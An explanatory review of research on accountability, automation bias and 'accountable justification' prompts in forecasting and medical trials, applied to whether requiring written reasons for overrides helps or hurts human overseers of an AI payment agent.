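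Having to justify a decision does make people think better under favourable conditions. In experiments by Tetlock and others in the 1980s, accountable people relied less on first impressions, paid more attention to the circumstances behind others' behaviour, and were less overconfident when predicting it. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for American intelligence agencies, add that accountability can make people take contrary evidence more seriously. An overseer who has watched an agent pay 200 invoices correctly needs to do this when the next one looks slightly odd.

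They also list cases where accountability made judgment worse. Accountable people have kept putting money into failing projects, avoided risk and uncertainty too readily, and accepted plausible but faulty reasoning. In one experiment that Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision-makers who had insecure jobs and answered to a sceptical board were the most likely to put more resources into a failing policy. An overseer who approved a supplier's last ten invoices may be in a similar position, because rejecting the eleventh invites questions about the others.

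Thinking harder can make judgment worse. People given one useful clue and several useless ones tend to make weaker predictions than people given only the useful clue, because they treat the useless details as evidence. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, and Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that accountability made it stronger. An overseer who has to fill a paragraph may start giving weight to the supplier's odd email address or the invoice's unusual font, when all that matters is whether the account number matches.

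In the largest review of the evidence, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) examined 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They report that accountability had many desirable effects on people's decisions and behaviour, but warn that laboratory results do not always carry over to public administration. The most common effect was that accountable people took longer to decide. That fits Liu's experiment, where a one-minute wait reduced bias about as much as writing reasons did.

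Their method makes "numerous" hard to interpret. According to the review's supplement, Aleksovska and colleagues scored each test 1 if accountability had a positive effect, −1 if it had a negative one and 0 if it had none, then averaged the scores. Two tests with a positive effect and one with no effect would average 0.67, whether the effects were large or tiny. Only 26 tests measured the quality of decisions, the outcome that matters most for an overseer. The rest measured such things as how people negotiate, present themselves or rate colleagues.

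### Should overseers answer for their reasons or their results?

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for whether it turned out well (outcome accountability). Requiring written reasons is mainly a form of process accountability, because a reviewer who reads the note "bank details differ from the contract" can judge the reasoning without knowing whether the payment was fraudulent.

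Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for judging people by their results and the case for judging them by their process. Results depend partly on luck, so judging people by them can be unfair, and people find ways to improve the figures without improving the work. When the food company Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth. But people judged by their process can also spend their effort on convincing superiors that they are rigorous. Judging by results gives dissenters some protection, because an analyst dismissed by colleagues as careless gets credit if she turns out to be right. Overseers who disagree with a generally reliable agent could benefit from the same protection.

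Earlier laboratory research mostly favoured process accountability, where people answer for how they make a decision, over outcome accountability, where they answer for the result. But many of those experiments lasted one session and used tasks with a known best method. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of accountability over ten months in a forecasting tournament. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to process accountability, outcome accountability or both. The volunteers gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date, and could write justifications and update their forecasts.

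The process condition resembled a rule that requires written reasons and grades them. Half of a forecaster's process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful her written justifications were and how well they applied a set of forecasting guidelines. The other half measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. Forecasters in the outcome condition received the same training but were scored only on accuracy.

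The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 75% chance of happening, and therefore a 25% chance of not happening, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens. The table gives the score for each group's average forecast and how often readers changed their own forecasts after seeing a written justification from that group.

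| Forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readers changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The people who wrote the most persuasive justifications made the least accurate forecasts. Readers who changed their forecasts after seeing a justification usually became more accurate, but each change helped about as much whichever group the writer belonged to. A company that grades its overseers on their written reasons should therefore expect more convincing notes, but their decisions may not improve.

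The gap in accuracy was smaller for individuals than for group averages. Chang and colleagues found that individual forecasters who answered for their process had Brier scores only 0.018 worse than those who answered for their results, and on another measure of error the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap also grew over the season, perhaps because people who answered for results were freer to drop methods that weren't working.

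The same researchers report a larger gap in favor of outcome accountability when it is compared with no accountability, with Brier scores of 0.282 and 0.411. Accountability may not fully explain this gap, because the researchers say the groups were not well matched. The forecasters without accountability also received no feedback on their results, so they had less chance to learn.

Whether process or outcome accountability works better may depend on the task. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combines nine experiments and finds no overall difference. It then splits the experiments by task complexity and finds that outcome accountability did better on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, while process accountability did better on simple ones, by about one standard deviation. The split is weak evidence because only three experiments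 counted as simple and results still varied greatly within both groups. The list of experiments also gives identical group sizes for two unrelated studies, which looks like an error.

If the pattern holds, different parts of an overseer's work should probably be judged differently. Comparing an account number with a contract is simple, and a reviewer can tell from the overseer's note whether she did it. Judging whether a supplier will deliver is closer to forecasting, so results should count for more. But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, and an overseer who stops a payment usually doesn't. A company that judged overseers only by visible results would notice the errors they missed but give them little credit for good overrides.

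### Can giving reasons make a judgment worse?

*Thinking Too Much*, by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991), provides the best-known evidence that explaining a judgment can make it worse. Students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for a consumer magazine. Some students simply rated the jams, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the trained tasters' (an average correlation of 0.55). Others first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and their average correlation was only 0.11. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing courses made choices that agreed less with the opinions of people who had taken those courses.

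Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people often don't know why they like something. When asked for reasons, they give whatever is plausible and easy to put into words, such as a jam's chunkiness, and then change their opinion to fit. The same could happen to an experienced overseer who senses that an invoice is wrong. If the only features she can describe look normal, she may talk herself into approving it.

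However, judging jam is very different from checking invoices. The jam experiment had only about 50 students, and they were judging taste, for which expert opinion is a debatable standard. An overseer comparing two account numbers isn't relying on an intuition that putting reasons into words could disrupt.

A related finding of Schooler's has held up in a large replication. In 1990 he and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a robber's face were worse at picking him out of a line-up. More than 20 laboratories repeated the work for a report published in 2014. When witnesses wrote the description shortly before the line-up, correct identifications fell by about 16 percentage points. When they wrote it right after watching the robbery and saw the line-up later, the fall was about four points. So describing a face can make it harder to recognize, which makes the jam result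 more believable but doesn't replicate it.

An experiment closer to oversight found neither this kind of harm nor any benefit. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) asked people in Berlin to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Remembering similar bugs worked better in one version of the task, and weighing the features by a rule worked better in the other. The researchers suspected that having to justify judgments would push people towards rules, making them less accurate in the first version and more accurate in the second.

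Participants made 250 judgments with feedback. The justification group had to explain 20 of these, chosen at random, right after making them and well enough for another person to reproduce the judgment. Good explanations improved their chances of winning a €50 voucher. In the memory task, their average error on new bugs was 6.2 points on a 50-point scale, against 5.5 for people who explained nothing. In the rule task, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. These differences were small compared with the variation between people. For the memory task, the data were about five times as likely if justification had no effect as if it did. People in the justification group were no more likely to use rules, but they were less confident about the judgments they had to explain.

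Applying a two-sided reasons rule to only a random sample of decisions saves a lot of writing, but Hoffmann and colleagues found no sign that people take more care over all their decisions when they don't know which one they will have to explain. Their participants already had money at stake on every judgment, though, so they may have been trying as hard as they could. The researchers also asked only for a reproducible explanation, whereas an auditor who might challenge an overseer's decision would give her more reason to take care.

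### Does it help when the advice comes from a machine?

In the experiments so far, people made judgments without a machine's recommendation. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who also worked on the 1989 experiment, later studied people who had one. Her report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a simplified flight simulator in which 80 students kept a cursor on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

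The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Participants who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for those who had never had one. The aid also gave six false instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Participants followed 3.92 of these on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, participants thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so they were not following it out of blind faith.

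The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 events where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong. By the break-even calculation used for missed errors and needless overrides, the aid does more harm than good if the mistakes it causes are more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the mistakes it prevents. The aid itself was right on 88 events, so the students checking it added less than one correct response.

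Participants who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that accountability plays a role, but the correlation can't show whether feeling less responsible caused the errors.

Skitka also tested other remedies, with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second person to help monitor did not reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Telling people in training that they must check each instruction made no reliable difference. Training that explained how people over-rely on such aids reduced the average number of false instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six, with ordinary training, to 2.59, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. So an on-screen reminder or a second approver may help less than a manager expects.

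Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability directly in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students in a simulated flight task. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer false instructions. This result gives the most reason to hope that accountability can improve the supervision of AI agents. It also shows that people were able to catch more of the machine's errors than they usually did.

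The result is less encouraging for a rule that requires reasons only for overrides. People held accountable for accuracy have to defend following the machine as much as ignoring it. If anything, the experiment supports requiring reasons for both decisions, or telling overseers that someone will check how often they are right.

Professionals were harder to influence. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka, Susan Heers and Burdick put 25 airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Regardless of what the researchers had told them, pilots who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. Perhaps working pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instruction adds little. Careful pilots may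 also be more likely both to check and to say they feel accountable, so the feeling may not be the cause. With 25 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the instruction.

Some of the pilots later described cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. This is a problem for any override log that overseers fill in after the event. An overseer who stopped a payment on a hunch may sincerely write that the bank details looked wrong, and an auditor would need a record of what was on her screen to check that.

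Having to justify a decision may also have a different effect when people have a decision aid. In a 1990 study, the accounting researcher Robert Ashton asked auditors to rate corporate bonds and gave some of them a mechanical aid that suggested a rating. Justification, financial incentives and feedback improved the ratings of auditors who had no aid, but not of those who had it. This may be because auditors under pressure tried to outdo the aid and departed from it in the wrong cases. If so, the pressure made them defer to the aid less, which is a reason not to assume that every demand for justification makes people more deferential.

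### Which answer does the organisation seem to want?

Which way a reasons rule pushes overseers probably depends on what they believe their audience wants. If a system accepts every approval without explanation but requires a paragraph for every rejection, an overseer can reasonably conclude that the organisation regards agreeing with the agent as normal. Once she believes she knows her audience's view, Tetlock's model predicts that she will drift towards approving. In the 1989 experiment, people drifted towards their audience's view only if they had organised their thoughts before taking a position. An overseer who knows the rule is likely to do the same, because she will start composing her explanation while deciding whether to reject.

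If she overrides the agent anyway, she has already committed herself by the time the box for reasons appears. Under the model, she would then defend her decision one-sidedly, so the same rule could make her too reluctant to override and, when she does, too sure she was right. Her manager would read a log of confident notes that left out her doubts.

Other hints about what a manager wants can outweigh the form. At a company that has just lost a lot of money to fake suppliers, staff will know that their manager wants more payments stopped, and they might reject payments more readily under the same rule. Staff should be most likely to drift towards agreeing with the agent where managers care most about speed, or have just paid a lot for the agent and want it to succeed.

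An ordinary override log falls well short of the conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review. The overseer knows in advance that she will have to explain a rejection, and she will probably accept that her employer has a right to ask. But she can guess what her reviewer wants, and the reviewer may not have seen the invoice and may care more about delays than accuracy. A two-sided rule removes the form's hint about what the reviewer wants, but overseers will soon learn the reviewer's views by noticing which of their notes come back with questions.

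None of these experiments tested a one-sided rule for overriding an AI agent, so the drift is a prediction from related evidence. Tetlock and Mellers argue that accountability can change how much evidence analysts want before they raise an alarm without making them better at recognising threats. If a one-sided rule has only this effect, overseers will reject fewer proposals while their sensitivity, d′, stays about the same, whereas d′ will rise if the rule makes them think better.

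## What happens when only those who depart from a recommendation must explain?

In some forecasting and medical studies, people received a recommendation from a statistical program or a clinical guideline and had to write down their reasons only if they departed from it. These are the closest tests so far of requiring reasons only for overrides, although none involved an AI agent.

### A reason, or just an extra step?

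Many companies forecast sales with a program that extends the pattern of past sales. This works well in ordinary weeks, but the program doesn't account for a half-price offer that starts on Monday, so a manager who knows about the offer should change the forecast. Earlier research had found that people make unnecessary changes to reliable forecasts and, when a special event is coming, ignore forecasts that would be an ideal starting point.

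In *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, Goodwin (2000) tested three simple remedies in an experiment. One made the program's forecast the default, so that people had to ask explicitly to change it. Another required them to record a reason for any change. In the third, they stated how much to add or subtract instead of giving a new forecast. Having to ask and having to give a reason both led people to make better use of the program's forecasts and improved accuracy. Stating the size of the change was less successful.

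This is encouraging for a rule that requires reasons, because the program's forecast was sometimes wrong. If the rule had only made people leave the forecast alone, they would have been less accurate whenever there was a special event. Still, overall accuracy can improve even if people stop making some good changes, as long as they also stop making enough bad ones.

An explicit request also worked, even though it required no reason. Perhaps the reasons rule helped mainly through friction, the extra effort or delay that makes an option less convenient. Either requirement would probably stop a manager from raising a forecast from 410 to 415 out of habit. But friction stops people who don't care enough to take the extra step, whatever their grounds, while a demand for reasons should stop people who have no grounds they would be willing to write down. An overseer who distrusts every foreign supplier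 will click through a confirmation box but may hesitate to type "the supplier is foreign". An overseer with a faint but justified doubt might let the payment through whether she faced a confirmation box or a demand for reasons.

If requiring an explanation affects decisions mainly by adding friction, a company could replace the written explanation with a confirmation button. Its staff would have much less to write, but the log would no longer record why they rejected a recommendation.

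### Antibiotics for colds

American doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, although the vast majority of these infections are caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't treat. Teaching doctors the guidelines has had modest effects, perhaps because most already know them. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the design of a trial of other approaches. One was accountable justification, in which the medical record system prompts clinicians who depart from a guideline to give a written reason that others can read.

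The prompt appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these diagnoses. It contained a summary of the guideline and instructions to tick a box and write her reason if she still wanted to prescribe, with no ready-made reasons to choose from. It also included a warning that colleagues could see what she wrote, and that if she left the space empty, the patient's record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the order, she didn't have to write anything.

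Persell and colleagues expected the prompt to work in several ways, only one of which involves accountability to other people. A clinician might worry about what colleagues would think of her reason. The prompt also reminds her what her profession recommends just as she is about to depart from it, and it makes not prescribing the easier option. It may also work through regret, because people tend to regret a bad outcome more when they caused it by acting than by doing nothing.

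Daniella Meeker and colleagues, who published the results in 2016, randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three of the interventions for 18 months. Besides accountable justification, these were suggested alternatives (a prompt listing other treatments) and peer comparison (a regular email on whether the clinician was among the lowest prescribers). Everyone, including the control group, received some teaching on the guidelines. The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits where the diagnosis did not call for them.

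| Group | At the start | After 18 months | Change relative to control, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

Accountable justification cut prescribing by seven points more than the control condition did, which remains the best result any rule requiring reasons has had in a randomised trial. Prescribing in the control practices fell by 11 points without any prompt, perhaps because clinicians had just studied the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching them. An organisation that introduced the prompt everywhere and compared its records before and after would therefore have credited it with the whole 18-point fall.

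The trial leaves unclear whether clinicians prescribed fewer antibiotics because they had to give a reason or because the prompt interrupted them. The suggested alternatives prompt also interrupted clinicians and steered them away from antibiotics, but it didn't ask them to justify anything. Its estimated effect was only two points smaller than that of accountable justification, and the intervals overlap. However, its effect was not statistically distinguishable from chance, while the effect of accountable justification was. The alternatives prompt may also have had a separate advantage, because it gave clinicians something to offer patients who expected a prescription.

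In medicine, the equivalent of a missed error is a patient who needed an antibiotic and didn't get one. To find such patients, Meeker and colleagues counted those who received no antibiotic and returned within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. The rate was about 0.4% in the control practices. It was clearly higher in only one group, the practices with both accountable justification and peer comparison, where it was about 1.4%. That difference could be chance, since the researchers compared seven groups with the control group, and a patient can also catch a new infection after a correct decision. But this is the kind of harm to expect if the pressure to follow a recommendation becomes strong enough that people follow it even when they should make an exception.

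Much of the benefit disappeared once the prompts stopped. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues followed the practices for another year and reported in 2017 that inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% where clinicians had used accountable justification. In the control practices it fell from 14.2% to 11.8%, so a gap of eight points shrank to less than two. Practices that had received peer comparison kept more of their advantage. More of the improvement should have lasted if writing reasons had taught clinicians to think differently about antibiotics. The rebound could mean that the inconvenience of giving a reason had reduced prescribing, but accountability explains it equally well, because clinicians no longer had to expect colleagues to read their reasons.

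Clinicians can also avoid the prompt, because it appears only for certain diagnoses and they choose the diagnosis. A doctor who wants to prescribe without giving a reason could record pneumonia instead of bronchitis. Recording sinusitis would still trigger the prompt, but it would remove the visit from the trial's main measure, which is one reason the researchers planned to track those diagnoses separately. An overseer of an AI agent may have similar options. For example, she could edit a payment to zero if her company requires a reason for rejecting payments but not for editing them.

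### Opioids for acute pain

A second large trial tested accountable justification on opioid prescribing and found a much smaller effect. In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) studied 22,616 patients at 48 American practices. The patients had come in with new back pain, joint pain, headaches or similar complaints, and had not had an opioid for a year. Opioids are only occasionally the right treatment for these complaints.

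The design comes closer than the antibiotic trial to separating the effect of writing a reason from the effect of being interrupted. Clinicians in every group, including the control group, saw an alert with a safe-prescribing checklist when they ordered an opioid. Some practices also asked for a written reason, some sent clinicians monthly emails comparing them with their peers, and some did both. Accountable justification therefore added only the writing, and the knowledge that others could read it, to the alert.

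Clinicians prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients in the control group, 3.6% with accountable justification, 2.6% with peer comparison and 1.9% with both. After adjusting for differences between practices, Kraemer and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.74 for justification, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.18. Because prescribing was rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates, so the best estimate is a fall of about a quarter, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of more than half to a modest rise. For peer comparison, the odds ratio was 0.60, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.96.

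The trial had few opioid prescriptions left to prevent, so this result doesn't prove that written reasons do nothing. The researchers had expected clinicians to prescribe opioids to about 20% of such patients, and planned the trial to detect a fall of 2.5 percentage points from there. By the time it ran, doctors across America had become far more cautious, and only 703 patients in the whole trial received an opioid at the first visit.

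The trial also doesn't show that peer comparison works better than written reasons, because the two intervals overlap for most of their length. The practices assigned to peer comparison already had the same odds ratio, 0.60, in the months before anyone received an email. Clinicians knew which group they were in, so they may have changed their habits in anticipation. Or perhaps these practices prescribed fewer opioids to begin with, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no accurate records from before the trial.

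Two details of the prompt may have weakened it. The people who governed the record systems asked the researchers not to record when a clinician gave no justification, so leaving the space blank was less embarrassing than in the antibiotic trial. The alert also arrived late. Across all four groups, clinicians went ahead with the prescription 88% of the time after seeing the alert, and Kraemer and colleagues suspect that they had already made up their minds. That would fit Liu's results for judges who gave the verdict first. However, the antibiotic prompt also appeared only after the clinician had placed an order, so bad timing can't fully explain why only one of the trials succeeded.

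Over the following year, 12.9% of patients at practices with accountable justification alone received an opioid, compared with 10.4% in the control group, and more of them went on to long-term use. The difference in long-term use largely disappeared after adjustment, so there is no good reason to think the prompt caused harm, but it doesn't seem to have had a lasting benefit either.

### Tests and treatment for older patients

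Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, tried to reduce three kinds of unnecessary care: blood tests for prostate cancer (PSA tests) in men aged 76 and over, urine tests without a specific reason on record in women aged 65 and over, and diabetes drugs that push the blood sugar of patients aged 75 and over lower than guidelines recommend. They randomly assigned 60 practices around Chicago to either a short online course or the course plus 18 months of alerts in the record system.

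The alerts described the harms of unnecessary care and showed clinicians what the guidelines or their colleagues favoured. For PSA and urine tests, but not for diabetes drugs, the alerts also prompted clinicians who went ahead to write a reason, and entered "No justification given" if they didn't. Relative to the control group, annual rates per 100 patients fell by 8.7 for PSA tests, 5.5 for urine tests without a specific reason, and 1.4 for diabetes overtreatment.

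The alerts that asked for reasons had the larger effects, but the gap might have existed without that request, because a doctor can skip a test more easily than she can change a patient's long-standing treatment. Most of the difference in PSA testing came from a rise in the control group, while testing in the practices with alerts barely changed.

The result for urine tests raises a different doubt, because Persell, Petito and colleagues counted a test as unnecessary if the record contained no diagnosis that would explain it. A clinician could therefore improve her figures by ordering the same tests and recording her reasons more carefully. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that the total number of urine tests also fell slightly, by about one per 100 women. The improvement probably reflects both fewer unnecessary tests and better record-keeping. A company that measures its overseers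 by the share of overrides with an adequate explanation will likewise be unable to tell from that share alone whether they are making fewer unjustified overrides or writing better explanations.

The diabetes alerts led to more cases of poorly controlled diabetes, meaning an HbA1c above 9%. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. Among patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled with drugs, the share who later went above 9% rose from 1.0% to 2.8% in the practices with alerts and fell from 2.5% to 1.6% in the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.47 extra cases per 100 patients (95% interval 0.04 to 1.20). Emergency visits for high blood sugar did not increase.

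This harm shows how a push towards a generally sound recommendation can hurt some of the people it doesn't suit. The researchers found it only because they had decided in advance to look for patients with too little treatment as well as patients with too much. But the diabetes alerts didn't ask for reasons, so this harm isn't evidence about the effect of writing them.

HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that in the year after the alerts stopped, PSA testing rose again in the practices that had used them. The difference in diabetes treatment vanished, but the reduction in unexplained urine tests persisted. Perhaps clinicians had got used to recording why they ordered a urine test and found that easier to keep up than limiting tests and treatment, though nobody has tested this. The researchers recommend leaving such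 alerts in place, or showing them less often so that clinicians don't tire of them.

Because every alert combined several techniques, the trial can't show how much the request for reasons contributed. Persell, Petito and colleagues compare their results with a 2022 trial by Ho and colleagues, which used similar alerts but asked for no reasons and found no significant reduction in unnecessary care. That comparison suggests that asking for reasons helps, but the alerts in Ho's trial also left out information about harms and colleagues' habits. In a non-randomised study of older veterans in Los Angeles, a simple recommendation against PSA tests seemed to reduce testing without any request for reasons.

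### What does friction do on its own?

Several other studies changed how much effort a choice took without asking anyone to justify it. If effort influences choices as strongly as Goodwin's result suggests, these studies should show an effect too.

Wang (2026), in *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, studied a Chinese hospital that changed the defaults in its prescribing software. The system filled in a low dose and moved the recommended way of giving each drug to the top of the menu. Dosing errors immediately fell by 39%, and errors in how the drug was to be given fell by 46%, even though doctors wrote no reasons for departing from the defaults. Errors then gradually rose again, but Wang could not tell whether the defaults were losing their effect or the rise was seasonal. The study covered only one hospital and had no control group, so something else that changed at the same time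 could have caused part of the initial drop.

Extra work seems to have had a similar effect at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health care provider. A state law required doctors to offer naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, when they prescribed opioids to patients at higher risk of overdose. Kaiser added prompts to its record system to make sure they did. Naloxone orders rose, as expected. *Opioid and Naloxone Prescribing Following Insertion of Prompts* reports that opioid orders also fell, although the law did not require doctors to prescribe fewer opioids.

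Jason Doctor, the study's senior author, told Medical Xpress (2022) that the administrative burden had made physicians "more thoughtful" about when to choose opioids. This is possible, but the study measured prescriptions, and doctors might also prescribe less to avoid the extra work. More thoughtful doctors would mainly reduce prescriptions for patients who don't need the drug, while doctors avoiding paperwork would prescribe less to anyone whose case triggers the prompt, including some people in severe pain. The study also had no control group, and opioid prescribing was falling across the country at the time.

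Other prompts without written reasons have achieved little. In a randomised trial described in CTSA CCOS's *Can Digital Alerts Curb Antipsychotic Prescribing in Dementia Care?*, researchers at UCLA used an alert to warn doctors about the risks of giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. If a doctor went ahead, the system defaulted to a lower dose for a shorter time. Overall prescribing did not fall significantly, although the alert had more effect on doctors who prescribed these drugs heavily. Small pilots can also overstate a prompt's effect. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* reports that gentle prompts about diabetes drugs improved adherence to a guideline by about five points in a two-clinic pilot but had no effect in the full trial.

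*Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes*, a review of 54 randomised trials in primary care, found that such prompts made clinicians' documentation more complete and accurate. The evidence that they improved care or patients' health was less consistent. An organisation that adds a reasons box can therefore probably expect fuller records, but should be less confident that decisions will improve.

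These studies suggest that friction alone can change behaviour in some settings, and that requiring a written reason does not always do so. Only Goodwin directly compared an explicit request with a recorded reason, and he used forecasts, where a mistake harmed nobody. Kraemer and colleagues came close to such a comparison by giving everyone the alert, but too few patients received opioids for a clear result.

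### Two more opioid trials

The AESOPS trial tested prompts about opioids on 555 clinicians in Illinois and California. The prompts combined accountable justification with changed defaults and precommitments, in which a clinician agrees in advance to a course of action, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Application of Economics & Social Psychology to Improve Opioid Prescribing Safety*, a copy of the trial's public registration. The control group received only teaching about the guidelines. The trial finished in August 2023 and its organisers posted results to the registry in March 2025, according to Syfrah, a site that tracks registered trials. Syfrah lists only the protocol paper, and there seems to be no published analysis yet. Even a clear result would not show how much the request for a reason had contributed, because clinicians received it together with the other measures.

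The other trial, mPROVEN, is more relevant to AI because a machine-learning model selects the patients the prompts concern. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Each week the model uses medical records to estimate every eligible patient's risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. It flags patients whose estimated risk would have put them in roughly the top 7.5% of its training group.

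The researchers randomly assigned 181 practices in and around Pennsylvania to three groups. Clinicians in the first group see nothing new, those in the second see the flag, and those in the third see the flag and two kinds of prompt. One prompt suggests prescribing naloxone. The other asks for a written reason if the clinician starts a flagged patient on opioids, orders a high dose, or combines opioids with benzodiazepines, sedatives that make an overdose more likely.

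A clinician can dismiss the request for a reason, but it reappears at the next visit where it applies. If she writes something, it does not reappear for three months. Unless someone checks the reasons, typing a few words is the quickest way to stop the interruptions, so clinicians have a motive to write boilerplate.

The main outcome is a score from 0 to 3, with one point each for having naloxone, avoiding a high opioid dose and not combining opioids with benzodiazepines. Enrolment of the 798 patients in the main analysis ended in May 2025, and the researchers expect results by mid-2027 on whether the prompts add anything to the flag. Because the same clinicians receive both prompts, the comparison between groups can't show which one was responsible for any effect.

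The separate parts of the score may help show which prompt had an effect, since only the naloxone prompt is aimed at the first point and only the request for reasons is aimed at the other two. But when Gellad and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that most of the improvement would be in naloxone. They expected the share of patients with naloxone to rise from 12% to 20.7%, the share avoiding high doses from 90% to 92.7%, and the share avoiding the combination from 94% to 95.3%. Naloxone accounts for about two-thirds of that expected gain, so any improvement in the overall score may come mostly from the naloxone prompt, which doesn't ask for reasons.

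The trial also differs from overseeing an agent. The model estimates how much danger a patient is in, but it doesn't write the prescription or recommend a dose. A clinician who gives a reason is defending her own choice of drug, which she can do without deciding whether the model is right about the patient.

### Were the departures mistakes in the first place?

In the successful medical trials, the recommendation was nearly always right. Antibiotics do nothing for a cold, and a prostate cancer test seldom helps a man of 80. Clinicians who departed from the guideline were usually making a mistake, so almost anything that made them depart less often would have improved their decisions, even if it made them no better at judging which patients needed an exception.

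The formula for weighing missed errors against needless overrides makes the point more precise. Suppose a rule causes people to drop some of their overrides at random, good and bad alike, and let q be the share of overrides that are correct. Each dropped override then has a probability q of becoming a missed error, which costs a, and a probability 1 − q of preventing a needless override, which saves b. On average, the rule reduces the total loss only if

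qa < (1 − q)b.

If one in a hundred antibiotic prescriptions for colds is correct, q is 0.01, and the rule helps unless a missed error is more than 99 times as harmful as a needless override. The harm is probably below that threshold when most missed errors involve minor infections that a doctor can treat a few days later, but it could exceed it if many were life-threatening.

The invented payment agent example gives the opposite result. Without a reasons rule, 60 of the overseer's 100 overrides were correct, so q is 0.6, and dropping overrides at random helps only if a missed error costs less than two-thirds as much as a needless override. If she dropped 45 at random, about 27 would be correct and 18 needless. At the costs assumed earlier (£500 for a missed error and £50 for a needless override), the company would be £12,600 worse off. A prompt that helped in the clinic would therefore lose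 money in the accounts department, even if it had the same effect on how often people depart from the recommendation.

Real overseers might drop their weakest overrides first instead of choosing at random. The overseer in the original example did this, and the company still lost money. To find out whether requiring reasons helps people choose which overrides to drop, researchers would have to include many wrong recommendations and count how many of them people caught. The medical trials could hardly do this, because they mostly used the guideline to define the right answer. A doctor who correctly prescribed an antibiotic for an exceptional case of bronchitis would have counted as a failure. The return visits and HbA1c tests were meant to catch such cases, but they covered only some of the ways following the guideline could go wrong.

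Goodwin's experiment is the exception, because the forecasts were sometimes wrong and he could compare people's changes with what happened. It is the best evidence that a rule applied only to people who depart from a recommendation can improve decisions when the recommendation isn't always right. In the same experiment, requiring people to ask for a change worked even when they didn't have to give a reason.

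The antibiotic prompt's designers also listed other illnesses that might make the guideline inapplicable, and switched the prompt off for patients who had one of them. Clinicians could therefore prescribe in many of the most likely exceptions without giving a reason. A company can do the same where it knows an agent's weak points, for example by letting overseers reject any payment to a new bank account without comment. It can't do this for errors it hasn't foreseen, which are a large part of why it needs an overseer.

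## Does the rule push overseers to defer to the AI?

In most of the medical trials, clinicians departed from a recommendation less often when they had to explain why. An organisation whose agent is often wrong needs to know why its overseers override less often under the rule, because the remedy depends on the cause. Overseers may want to avoid the work of writing, believe the organisation expects them to agree with the agent, or fear the consequences if an override with their name on it turns out badly.

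### Effort, expectation and blame

If overseers defer because writing reasons takes effort, overrides should fall most when overseers are busy and the form is long. It shouldn't matter who reads the reasons, or whether anyone does. Any equally long delay, such as a confirmation box, would have the same effect. Making approvals just as slow would remove the effect.

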